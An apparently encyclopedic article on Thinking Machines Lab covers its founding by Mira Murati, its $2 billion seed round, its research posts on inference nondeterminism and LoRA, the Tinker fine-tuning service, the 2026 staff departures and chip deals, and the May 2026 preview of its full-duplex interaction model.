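# Interaction models and the first public view of Thinking Machines Lab

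## The lab's founding, money and first products, February to December 2025

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence company that Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded in February 2025. On 11 May 2026 the lab first publicly showed a model it had built itself. The model, TML-Interaction-Small, takes in sound, video and text continuously and can talk at the same time, whereas most voice assistants wait for the user to stop before answering. *Interaction Models*, the lab's post accompanying the demonstrations, calls systems that work this way "interaction models". The preview drew attention for what the model could do and because people had waited so long for it. Investors had put $2 billion into the lab by July 2025, but it showed no model of its own for fifteen months after its founding. During that time it published research and sold a service for customising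 other companies' models.

### Some terms

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. Most people know such models from turn-based chat services like ChatGPT, where the user writes a message, sends it and reads the reply. The model receives nothing while the user is typing or speaking, and nothing new while it is answering unless the user interrupts. In May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab complained that this limits how much of a person's knowledge and judgement can reach the model, and compared it to two people trying to settle a serious disagreement by email.

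The limit is easier to see in speech. On a telephone, both people can talk and hear at once, which engineers call full-duplex. Most commercial voice assistants sound full-duplex but work like a walkie-talkie, on which one person must finish before the other begins. ByteByteGo's *Inside Thinking Machines’ Interaction Models* explains that these assistants are built around a language model that works in turns. A layer of helper programs transcribes the user's speech, predicts when the user has paused, and turns the model's text back into sound. Software like this, which does what the model cannot do itself, is called a harness. One part of the harness, voice-activity detection, tells speech from silence. Once a silence has lasted long enough, the harness treats the turn as over and passes the words to the model.

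The timing of every reply therefore depends on one of the least capable parts of the system. If a user pauses to think, the system may answer half a question. In the lab's example, a user who asks for a count of push-ups may hear "Sure thing!" and then nothing, because push-ups produce no speech and the harness never registers a new turn. A full-duplex model can work without this component because it handles input and output at the same time. The lab listed Moshi, PersonaPlex and Nemotron VoiceChat as earlier full-duplex systems, and described them as smaller models built for fast response rather than high scores on intelligence tests.

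On 11 May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab gave a research preview, a showing of unfinished work. Companies sometimes let selected testers use a system during a preview, while a public release is open to anyone who signs up or pays. At first, the lab let nobody use its model. The Verge Today's *Mira murati thinking machines ai interaction model* reported that the lab planned a limited preview for testers in the coming months and a wider release later in the year.

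Many companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Developers can download and customise an open-weight model without seeing its training data or source code (Fortune, 2026). The usual way to customise a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on data that the user has chosen. A legal team might fine-tune a general model on the regulations of one industry. The team pays only for the extra training, because the model has already learned to handle language in general.

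Many large models use a design called mixture of experts. The network contains many blocks, the "experts", and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the number active for any one token. The active number largely determines how much computing each token needs. TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion, or about 4 per cent, are active. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that the lab worked with a good deal in 2025, is named for its 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters.

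### Murati and the founding team

In her two years as OpenAI's chief technology officer, Murati oversaw the development of ChatGPT and the DALL-E image generators, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025). In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Murati briefly served as interim chief executive. Altman returned within days. Murati and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had raised concerns about Altman with the board before his dismissal, but both later signed a petition calling on the board to resign and reinstate him, according to Rumage's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* (2026).

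She left OpenAI in September 2024. By October Reuters was reporting that she was in talks to raise more than $100 million for a new company, a sum that would soon look small. When she launched Thinking Machines Lab on 18 February 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025) described it as a startup that would develop multimodal models, meaning models that handle images, sound or video as well as text. The first team included Barret Zoph, a research executive who had left OpenAI in the same month as Murati, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, who had left shortly before them. Rumage also counts Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz among the co-founders and puts the early team at about thirty people, some of them from Meta and the French company Mistral. (Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and others left later.)

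Murati set the company up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders' interests. eWeek summarised that purpose as helping people adapt AI systems to their own needs, laying the groundwork for more capable systems, and fostering open science. The lab's main rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, have the same legal form.

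### The founding statement

Thinking Machines Lab wrote in a short statement on its website that AI systems had advanced quickly but scientists' understanding of them had not kept up. It also said that a few top laboratories held most of the knowledge of how to train these systems, and that users still found them hard to adapt to their own needs and values. The lab therefore promised to "frequently publish technical blog posts, papers, and code", saying this would benefit outsiders and improve its own research culture.

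The passage most relevant to the May 2026 preview is about autonomous systems, which work on a task alone, perhaps for hours, and then return a result. "Instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems," the lab wrote, it was excited to build "multimodal systems that work with people collaboratively". It added that handling several kinds of input was critical to more natural communication and would help systems understand what a user intends.

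Thinking Machines Lab had this wording on its site by July 2025, ten months before the preview, so the lab did not write it afterwards to suit the product. A model that watches and listens while it talks fits the wording fairly well, but an ordinary chatbot that accepted pictures could arguably have fit it too, and the lab mentioned neither speech nor real-time response in 2025. By including the word "solely", the lab also left room for autonomous systems, and elsewhere in the statement it promised models "at the frontier of capabilities" in fields such as science and programming. By May 2026 its tone was sharper. It complained that other laboratories often treat the ability to work alone as a model's most important ability, and that people drop out of the work because the interface has no room for them.

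The lab made three safety commitments. It would prevent misuse of its released models while leaving users as much freedom as possible. It would share its methods for building safe systems with the rest of the industry. And it would help outside research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, by publishing code, datasets and model specs, which are documents that describe how a model should behave. The lab couldn't begin much of this until it had a model to release.

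### The seed round

A seed round is normally the first and smallest outside investment in a startup, often a few million dollars. Talks over the lab's seed round reportedly began in April 2025. On 23 June, Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the lab had raised close to $2 billion in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, with Accel and Conviction Partners among the other investors. The lab confirmed the $2 billion on 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) named further backers: the chip makers Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices, the software company ServiceNow, the investment arm of the network company Cisco, and the trading firm Jane Street. Hinchliffe's *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round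 made the impossible possible* (2025) called it the largest seed round ever, while SiliconANGLE called it probably one of the largest that any company had disclosed. Maginative's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B Seed Round* noted that the lab had no product or revenue at the time.

The lab's valuation was reported as $10 billion in June and $12 billion in July, but both figures fit the same deal. Bloomberg's sources had given $10 billion as the pre-money valuation, the lab's value before the investment. Adding the $2 billion of new cash gives a post-money valuation of $12 billion. At that valuation, the new investors together bought about a sixth of the company. SiliconANGLE and The American Bazaar both mistook the difference between the two figures for a rise in the lab's value.

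Murati seems to have kept unusual control over the lab. Rumage reports, without naming a source, that Murati's voting power outweighs that of the rest of the board, an arrangement that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has. If the report is right, the other directors could not outvote her even if they all wanted a product sooner.

When the lab raised the money, Murati promised on X that it would show its work within the next couple of months, The American Bazaar reported. The lab roughly kept to that schedule, publishing its first research post on 10 September and releasing its first product on 1 October.

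### Connectionism: the research posts

The lab named its research blog *Connectionism*, after an old term for the study of neural networks. The blog lists four posts from 2025. Horace He wrote the first, on why language models give different answers to the same question. Jeremy Bernstein published "Modular Manifolds", about a way of training neural networks, on 26 September. Schulman's post on fine-tuning models with less computing power appeared on 29 September, and Kevin Lu's appeared on 27 October. Lu wrote about "on-policy distillation", a method for training a model after its initial large training run. The posts by He and Schulman are the most closely related to what the lab did next.

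He began with the familiar fact that a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Part of the variation is deliberate. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks one partly at random. Developers can turn off this randomness by setting a value called the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. The answers should then be identical, but in practice they still differ.

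In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, He traces the problem to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of digits. With three digits, the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is rounded from 1,253.4 to 1,250. Adding a long list of numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so the total changes slightly. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, that slight change can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its output depends on that choice.

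The order changes from one run to the next because a server, to save time, handles requests that arrive together as one batch. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processors (GPUs), add numbers in an order that suits the size of the batch, so the answer one person gets depends on how busy the server is at that moment. Many engineers had blamed the GPUs themselves, whose many cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. He showed that this could not be the main cause, because the same matrix multiplication, run repeatedly on one GPU, gives exactly the same result every time, and so does a whole language model if the server receives exactly the same set of requests.

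The remedy was to write kernels that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, was the hardest case. To keep the GPU busy, a standard kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four portions of 250, but use a different number of portions under a different load. He fixed the portion size instead, so that 1,000 tokens always make three portions of 256 and one of 232.

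He then compared the new kernels with the standard ones on the Qwen3-235B-A22B model at temperature zero, giving it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with each. With the standard kernels, the model produced 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same. The new kernels were slower, though. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the better version of the new software.

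This also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training then adjusts its weights to make the successful kind of attempt more likely. If the program that generates the attempts rounds differently from the program that does the training, training adjusts the weights using attempts from a slightly different model. In He's experiment on mathematics problems, the model's scores collapsed partway through such a run. Exact agreement between the two programs prevented the collapse, as did an existing statistical correction. The lab nevertheless used kernels of this type for TML-Interaction-Small, and by then had cut the loss of speed to less than 5 per cent.

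Schulman wrote about the cost of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in a model and needs far more hardware than running it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a method from 2021, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives the adapted version of each grid of weights W as W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are two thin strips of new numbers whose product has the same shape as W. If W is 4,096 numbers on each side, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Two strips 16 numbers wide hold about 131,000 in total, less than 1 per cent as many. The width of the strips is called the rank, and a higher rank lets the add-on learn more.

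Engineers already used LoRA widely but disagreed about how much it reduced quality. Schulman and his colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning, searching for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every case. LoRA did just as well on small and medium-sized sets of examples. It did worse once the data exceeded the capacity of the add-on, and in some settings when each step used a large batch of examples. Attaching the add-ons only to the attention layers, as the method's inventors had recommended, worked poorly, even compared with a set-up that had about the same number of new parameters in other layers.

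The result was more striking for reinforcement learning, where LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The lab's explanation was that this kind of training gives the model little information to store. An attempt at a mathematics problem may run to thousands of tokens, but the model learns roughly whether it succeeded, which is about one bit of information. One experiment used some 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits in all. A rank-1 add-on for the model used, Llama-3.1-8B, has three million parameters, which is ample room for that much information.

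Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public library of open models, soon wrote a guide to reproducing the results with its own training software. The guide, Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, puts the computing needed at about 67 per cent of that for full fine-tuning. The word "match" calls for caution, however, because Schulman's team judged the two methods by how well the finished models performed. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked at the weights themselves and found that the two methods leave very different structures behind, so two models with the same score on the task they were tuned for can still differ in ways the score does not measure.

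### Tinker

The lab launched its first commercial product, Tinker, on 1 October 2025. Tinker is an online service for fine-tuning open-weight models, and it uses LoRA for all fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so many customers can share the same pool of machines while each trains a separate add-on. Thinking Machines Lab said this sharing lowers costs.

The customer writes a short Python program and runs it on an ordinary computer with no GPU. The program names the model to train and supplies the data and a loss function, a formula that scores how far the model's output is from what the customer wants. According to Thinking Machines Lab's documentation, *Tinker*, the program mainly uses a few commands. `forward_backward` runs a batch of data through the model and calculates which direction each of the add-on's weights should move to reduce the loss. `optim_step` then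 changes the weights. `sample` has the partly trained model write something, either to check progress or, in reinforcement learning, to collect attempts for scoring. The program repeats these steps until the customer is satisfied and can download the trained weights to run elsewhere.

The lab runs all the underlying infrastructure. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters does not fit on one GPU, so the lab spreads it over many, schedules the jobs, and recovers when a machine fails. To switch from a small model to a large one, the customer changes only a single name in their program.

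In an interview summarised by ZenML, which makes software for machine-learning teams, Schulman placed Tinker between the usual cloud training services and bare rented GPUs. He said the services hid too much for an expert to try a new algorithm, while renting GPUs left the expert to do all the engineering. He hoped researchers who later founded AI companies would build on Tinker rather than their own infrastructure. He also thought its few commands could express almost all the methods in use for training a model after its initial training. ZenML objected that he gave no examples or customer evidence in the interview to support this.

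Tinker's early users included a Princeton group that trained models to prove mathematical theorems and a Stanford chemistry group that trained one on chemical reasoning. Researchers at Berkeley ran an unusual form of reinforcement learning with several AI agents at once. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used Tinker for work on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even when they may be working against their operators. These projects were quite different, though Thinking Machines Lab picked the examples itself. All four groups were specialists, and Tinker suited them because, as Rumage observed, it made fine-tuning more accessible but still required considerable expertise.

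At first, Thinking Machines Lab offered Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models through the service. It admitted users from a waiting list and charged nothing, but planned to start charging within weeks. On 12 December 2025 the lab dropped the waiting list and added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two Qwen models that accept images. To demonstrate the image models, the lab fine-tuned the larger one to classify pictures of cars, flowers, pets and everyday objects. When it had only a few labelled pictures of each kind to learn from, it beat DINOv2, a well-known model built purely for vision.

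By the end of 2025, the lab had made progress on two parts of its founding statement by publishing research that others found useful and making large models easier to customise. It had not yet shown any results on the third part, multimodal systems that work alongside people. The models its customers trained all came from other companies, and the lab was reportedly trying to raise another $5 billion.

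Schulman, the chief scientist, gave the first indication of when that would change. He said on a podcast by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, that the lab planned to release its own models in 2026, Rumage reported. He also said that Tinker would handle more kinds of input and output, and that tools for people without much technical knowledge would come eventually. He compared the lab with OpenAI in its first years, when researchers worked in what he called "peace time" and could explore. According to ZenML's summary of his remarks, a company that started in 2025 had to catch up with the best existing systems while keeping some room for exploration. Neither Rumage nor ZenML reported what kind of model would come first or in which month.

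## Departures, a failed funding round and a computing deal, October 2025 to April 2026

### Meta's offers and the first co-founder to leave

The Wall Street Journal article *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported on 1 August that Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook's owner, Meta, had offered to buy Thinking Machines Lab a few months earlier and that Murati had refused. In the weeks after her refusal, according to the article, he approached more than a dozen of the lab's roughly 50 employees about jobs. Meta was recruiting from several rivals for a new "superintelligence" team, and had contacted more than 100 people at OpenAI and hired at least ten.

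Zuckerberg most wanted Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the lab. According to Jin and Hagey's sources, Tulloch's package could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years if he earned the top bonuses and Meta's shares did extraordinarily well. He turned it down, and none of his colleagues left either. Jin and Hagey attribute the refusals partly to loyalty. More than 20 people had followed Murati from OpenAI, where she was known for her lack of ego, and at the new lab even senior researchers had the title "member of technical staff".

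Meta and the lab both confirmed that Meta had made offers, but Meta disputes the reported amounts, which came from unnamed sources. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the description of Tulloch's package "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said the value of any such package depended on the share price rising. Wired had reported several offers ranging from $200 million to more than $1 billion. Stone replied that Meta had approached only a handful of people and that one offer was "sizeable", according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025). NDTV reported that Murati told Wired nobody at the lab had accepted.

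The evidence that Meta tried to buy the lab is weaker. Stone said that Meta was not interested in acquiring it, which does not rule out that Zuckerberg had once asked. Observer reports a rejected offer of $1 billion in mid-2025, and The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) gives roughly the same figure, but both attribute it to other reports. Jin and Hagey gave no price. A bid of $1 billion would have been strangely low, since investors were valuing the lab at $10 billion that June and Meta was reportedly prepared to pay Tulloch alone more than $1 billion. Later writers may have confused the bid for the company with the billion-dollar job offer in the Journal's headline.

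Tulloch decided in the autumn to join Meta, whose offer he had refused that summer. He told colleagues on Friday 10 October, nine days after the launch of Tinker, that he was leaving, and the lab confirmed it the next day. *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder departs for Meta* (Hagey and Bobrowsky, 2025) quoted a spokeswoman who said he had chosen "a different path for personal reasons". The American Bazaar reported that she also called his work "foundational". Tulloch had spent 11 years at Meta before joining OpenAI in 2023. The Next Web attaches the $1.5 billion figure to this move, but that was the summer offer, which Meta had disputed. The terms he accepted are not public.

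### The talks at $50 billion

A month after Tulloch left, the lab was seeking investment at a much higher valuation. On 13 November 2025 Bloomberg reported early talks at about $50 billion, and some of its sources thought the figure could reach $55 billion or $60 billion. Reuters' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines seeks $50 billion valuation in funding talks* (2025) said the lab did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the lab wanted to raise up to $5 billion. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*, which summarised that report, said the money would pay for research, hiring and computing, and that the lab was working on a consumer product, possibly a voice assistant. All these details came from unnamed sources, although the one about a voice assistant seems more credible in hindsight.

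The proposed price was high compared with the seed round, in which investors had paid about $120 million for each 1 per cent of the company. If $50 billion was the pre-money figure, $5 billion would have bought one-eleventh of the company, at about $550 million for each 1 per cent. In the four months between the seed round and this proposal, the lab had published its research posts and launched Tinker as a free trial, and a co-founder had left.

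*Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile by Veeravalli (2026) for the investment firm Contrary, presents the case for paying so much. Veeravalli argues that during large technological changes, investors put money early into whoever seems likely to own the infrastructure, as they did with British railways in the 1840s and fibre-optic cable in the 1990s. Tinker might become the standard way to train and adapt open models, much as Amazon's cloud service became a standard way to rent servers. The comparison also supports the opposite view, since Veeravalli reports that only a small fraction of the fibre-optic cable carried traffic during the boom. Veeravalli also notes that the lab still had no revenue in January 2026, and that nobody had shown at scale that its preferred approach, building systems that learn continually from experience, could beat training larger models.

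Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* says the lab was struggling in January 2026 to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, and was slower than OpenAI and other rivals to release products.

### January 2026: three researchers return to OpenAI

By then, three of the lab's most senior people had lost confidence in its direction. Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz were both co-founders. Some accounts also call the third, Sam Schoenholz, a founder, but the Fortune article *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) more precisely describes him as a member of the founding team. OpenAI therefore took two co-founders that month, and with Tulloch's move to Meta, three of the original six had left. Murati, John Schulman and Lilian Weng remained.

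On Monday 12 January, Schoenholz asked Murati to a meeting, where she also found Zoph and Metz. All four had worked together at OpenAI. According to Infinity Compliance, the three men had been urging Murati to make a deal with a larger company. Meta had discussed buying the lab, and Murati had grown closer to the chief executive of Anthropic, but neither had led to a deal. Veeravalli adds that the three asked Murati to give Zoph the final say over technical decisions. Murati answered that Zoph had not been productive enough in recent months. Veeravalli also reports that the three had already been talking to OpenAI and Meta about moving together.

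Murati fired Zoph two days later. At 4.13 that afternoon she announced on X that the company had "parted ways" with him and that Soumith Chintala was the new chief technology officer. At 5.11 Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, posted that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. A person familiar with the events told The Information that Metz and Schoenholz had resigned on Thinking Machines' Slack while Murati was explaining Zoph's dismissal at a staff meeting.

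Murati told staff that she had fired Zoph for poor performance and for speaking with competitors, according to The Information's source. Zoph told the Wall Street Journal that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving" and had never cited performance issues, The Independent reported. In an OpenAI memo that Bloomberg obtained, and that Kahn and Goldman quote, Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the lab's concerns about him.

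These accounts are partly compatible. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reported Simo's public statement that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", and Zoph has said that he contacted Sam Altman about returning as early as October. He had therefore been speaking with a competitor, as Murati said. Simo's memo also supports Zoph's point that he had raised the possibility of leaving before he lost his job. Only the two sides have spoken about whether his performance had really declined, and they disagree.

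Chintala, the new technology chief, had joined the lab from Meta before Murati promoted him. He created PyTorch, open-source software that researchers use to write and train a large share of the world's neural networks. Murati called him "a brilliant and seasoned leader" in a post reproduced in Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* (2026). His background suited a lab whose only product was a training service. Zoph did not stay long at OpenAI and has since moved to Google, according to TechCrunch's *Barret Zoph, the Thinking Machines co-founder ousted before joining OpenAI*.

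Within a day, on 15 January, two other researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reported to be leaving, Guy for OpenAI. Infinity Compliance counted about nine more employees, out of roughly 100, who had moved to OpenAI or received offers from it.

Kahn and Goldman asked a former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at the lab why this was happening. The researcher thought money mattered most and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages" to return. Unclear product plans had also frustrated people at the lab, though the researcher believed the lab had recently resolved this. Kahn and Goldman noticed that at OpenAI, Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph, who would report to Simo instead of the head of research. They thought this might mean the three wanted to build products. That interpretation agrees with Infinity Compliance's account of the men's complaints, but neither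 it nor the researcher's explanation comes from the men themselves.

The departures came while the lab was raising money. Several of its investors told The Information that the news had caught them completely off guard. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* cited another report that some were "rattled", and suggested that the round might be in jeopardy. The technology writer Siegler (2026) guessed that the lab would either announce the new funding soon to reassure potential recruits, or let a larger company absorb its team.

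Neither had happened by the end of April. The Next Web and TechCrunch's *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* still gave the lab's valuation as $12 billion, the figure from July 2025. The talks seem to have lapsed without a public announcement, so it is unclear whether investors refused the price or the lab stopped asking. The lab was back in talks with investors by autumn 2026.

### How many left, and who replaced them

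Departures continued in March. Joshua Gross, an engineer who had helped build Tinker from the start, joined Meta, where he now leads engineering teams. Devendra Chaplot left for Elon Musk's xAI.

Sources differ on how many of the founding team left. On 21 April The Next Web counted nine departures, with five people going to Meta (a figure Observer also gives), three to OpenAI and one to xAI. Three weeks later, Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026) counted 13, with seven going to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to xAI. Business Insider's count is probably more accurate, because its reporter checked LinkedIn profiles and spoke to four people with knowledge of the matter. The article puts the founding team at 42 people, which means the lab had lost just under a third of them. The Next Web's statement that the lab had lost "the majority" of its original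 team is wrong by either count.

Business Insider's sources gave two main reasons for the departures. The first was that rivals were offering very large sums, in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, according to a former employee who had compared notes with others. The lab's own careers page listed salaries of $350,000 to $475,000 for engineers. The second was the one-year cliff, a common startup rule under which employees receive none of their promised shares until they have worked for twelve months. They then receive the first portion at once and the rest monthly. The lab opened in February 2025, so many of its first employees reached the cliff early in 2026 and could leave with some of their shares. The rule helps explain the timing of the spring departures, but not Tulloch's, since he left about eight months after the launch.

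The lab meanwhile hired faster than it lost people. It grew from about 30 employees at its launch to about 50 in the summer of 2025, roughly 100 in January 2026 and more than 150 by mid-May. Many of the new employees came from the companies that were hiring away its staff. Kenny Yu came from the small group at Meta that builds the company's main language models. TechCrunch also lists Neal Wu, a founding member of the coding startup Cognition, Erik Wijmans from Apple, and Liliang Ren, who had worked on training code models at Microsoft. Carina Hong, the chief executive of the startup Axiom Math, told Business Insider that Thinking Machines Lab was the company that tried hardest to hire away her researchers.

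The lab was therefore not short of staff overall, but it had lost people who had already built leading models together, including its chief technology officer. In March it advertised for someone to redesign how it distributes equity, to "attract and retain highly sought-after talent".

### The Nvidia and Google agreements

On 10 March 2026 the lab and Nvidia jointly announced a multiyear partnership. The lab will deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of AI computers, and aims to start early in 2027. The two companies will also work together to design training and serving systems for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia, which had taken part in the seed round, put more money into the lab and called this a "significant investment". The companies did not disclose the amount or the valuation.

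A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power that AI companies use to describe the size of a data centre. Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) compares it to the supply for about 750,000 homes. With present designs, it can run several hundred thousand AI chips. The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes ‘significant investment’ in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity costs up to $50 billion, and that the Financial Times put the lab's chip supply alone at tens of billions. Huang's upper figure is 25 times what the lab had raised in its seed round. The lab could not have paid that from its own funds, and the companies did not disclose who would own the machines or how the lab would pay to use them.

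Capacity on this scale matters most for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of data. Tinker's customers skip that stage, but a lab that wants its own model has to go through it. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so doubling both the size of the model and the amount of data quadruples the work. Labs also need chips to test many ideas on small models before a large run, and for reinforcement learning and serving users afterwards. With more chips, a lab can do these things at the same time and finish each one sooner.

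Kahn and Goldman had suggested in January that a shortage of chips might be one reason researchers were leaving young laboratories. Established companies also complain of having too few, because they must divide them between research, training and millions of users. A new lab has few users and can give most of its chips to research, but it may struggle to get enough, since Nvidia gives priority to its largest customers. An agreement with Nvidia partly solves that problem.

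Nvidia's investment is weaker evidence of the lab's worth than an ordinary funding round would have been. The Next Web pointed out that Nvidia gains both from selling the chips and from owning part of a company that may become a large long-term customer. Some of the money it invested may return to it as payment for hardware. A venture capital firm investing at a $50 billion valuation would have profited only if its shares rose in value.

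The lab also needed chips before 2027. On 22 April 2026 Google Cloud (2026) announced an expanded agreement with the lab, a customer since 2025. The lab would be among the first to use Google's machines built on Nvidia's GB300 chips, the generation before Vera Rubin. In early tests, the lab's training and serving ran twice as fast on them as on the previous generation of chips. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026) reported that a source had told TechCrunch the deal was worth "single-digit billions", but Google gave no figure.

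Google's announcement also gives some idea of how the lab was using the machines. It mentions the lab's "frontier models", Tinker and reinforcement learning, and stresses how quickly the network can move a model's weights between groups of chips. In reinforcement learning, every update to the weights has to reach the chips that generate the model's attempts. If the copying is slow, those chips either wait or keep using an outdated version of the model. Google described the agreement as support for training frontier models, though faster copying would also benefit a lab that only resold fine-tuning.

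The lab could not have trained TML-Interaction-Small on any of the Vera Rubin capacity, because it showed the model in May 2026 and the first systems were not due until 2027. The expanded Google agreement came only 19 days before the preview, so most of the training must have run on computers that the lab had arranged earlier.

### Money, staff and computing

The lab's difficulties that winter made one another worse. Investors asked to value a company without revenue at $50 billion wanted some sign that it could build a competitive model. To build one, the lab needed experienced researchers and many chips, and had to pay for both before it had anything to sell.

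The failed round gave employees a financial reason to leave. A young company usually cannot match the cash salaries at Meta or Google, so it offers shares that may be worth far more later. If investors had agreed to a $50 billion valuation, shares priced at a $12 billion valuation would have been worth about four times as much on paper. Without a new round, employees had to weigh that possible gain against money they could have now. Kahn and Goldman note that Google and Meta had given some researchers stock that they could sell within months, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both talking about going public within a year or two. Each departure of a well-known researcher in turn gave investors another reason to hesitate, since venture capitalists dislike seeing a founding team break up.

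The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman also suggested that Simo had hired the three men partly to damage the lab's fundraising. This is one unnamed person's guess. The hiring could have hurt fundraising whether or not Simo intended it, and OpenAI had ordinary reasons to want back people who had worked on its models.

The lab secured computing power and some money through the March and April agreements without first settling its valuation. It still had no model of its own to show. Kahn and Goldman had complained in January that the lab had said little about its business plans or when it would release a widely available model. Even on 21 May, ten days after the preview, Puck's *The $2B Mira Murati Mystery* (2026) described the company as having "little to show for all that promise and capital".

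## What the May 2026 preview disclosed about the model and the lab's aims

On 11 May 2026 the lab published a long post about TML-Interaction-Small, with short videos of people talking to it. In it, the lab explained how the model works and argued that the rest of the industry was designing AI for the wrong way of working. Outsiders could not yet use the model and had to judge it from the lab's own account.

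### The argument for interactivity

The lab wrote that in most jobs, users can't "fully specify their requirements upfront and walk away". They discover what they want partly by seeing what they get, so the result improves if they can clarify and correct along the way. The lab quoted the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places and stays in the heads of the people there. It also quoted the political scientist James C. Scott on *metis*, the practical skill that people acquire through experience. If Hayek and Scott are right, even a very long prompt leaves out a good deal of what the user knows about the job.

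The lab quoted an Anthropic model card, the document published with a new model. According to the card, the model's benefits were less clear when people worked with it interactively, some users found it too slow, and long-running autonomous set-ups brought out its coding ability better. The lab took this as a sign that developers don't design today's models for working alongside people. But it could equally mean that programmers get more from a model by letting it work alone, and that labs focused on autonomy are serving them well. A user who dislikes the result can correct the instructions and run the task again.

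In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab conceded part of this in its essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. It accepted that AI can advance quickly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and can be stated completely, and nothing in the rules is hidden. It argued that most work is more like running a restaurant or a shop. Programming seems to fall between the two, because automated tests can check part of the goal but not whether customers will like the product.

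The lab then blamed the interface for keeping people out of the work. It took its standard of good communication from a 1991 chapter by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. In the lab's summary, communication works better when people can see and handle the same things, receive information as the other person produces it, and send and receive at the same time. A chat window offers little of this. But Clark and Brennan also listed advantages of writing, including that a reader can reread a message and a writer can revise it before sending it. A lawyer checking a contract may well value those things more than an instant reply. The users in Anthropic's model card had also complained about slowness, which a faster turn-based model would help with.

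Voice assistants already use a harness to hide some of the waiting, but the lab objected that the harness's components are much less intelligent than the model itself. ByteByteGo illustrates the problem with the request "interrupt me when I say something wrong". The component that decides when to speak works from sound alone. Only the language model can judge whether a statement is wrong, and it doesn't receive the statement until the user's turn is over. The request "Tell me when I've written a bug" fails for the same reason, and also because the component has no access to the screen.

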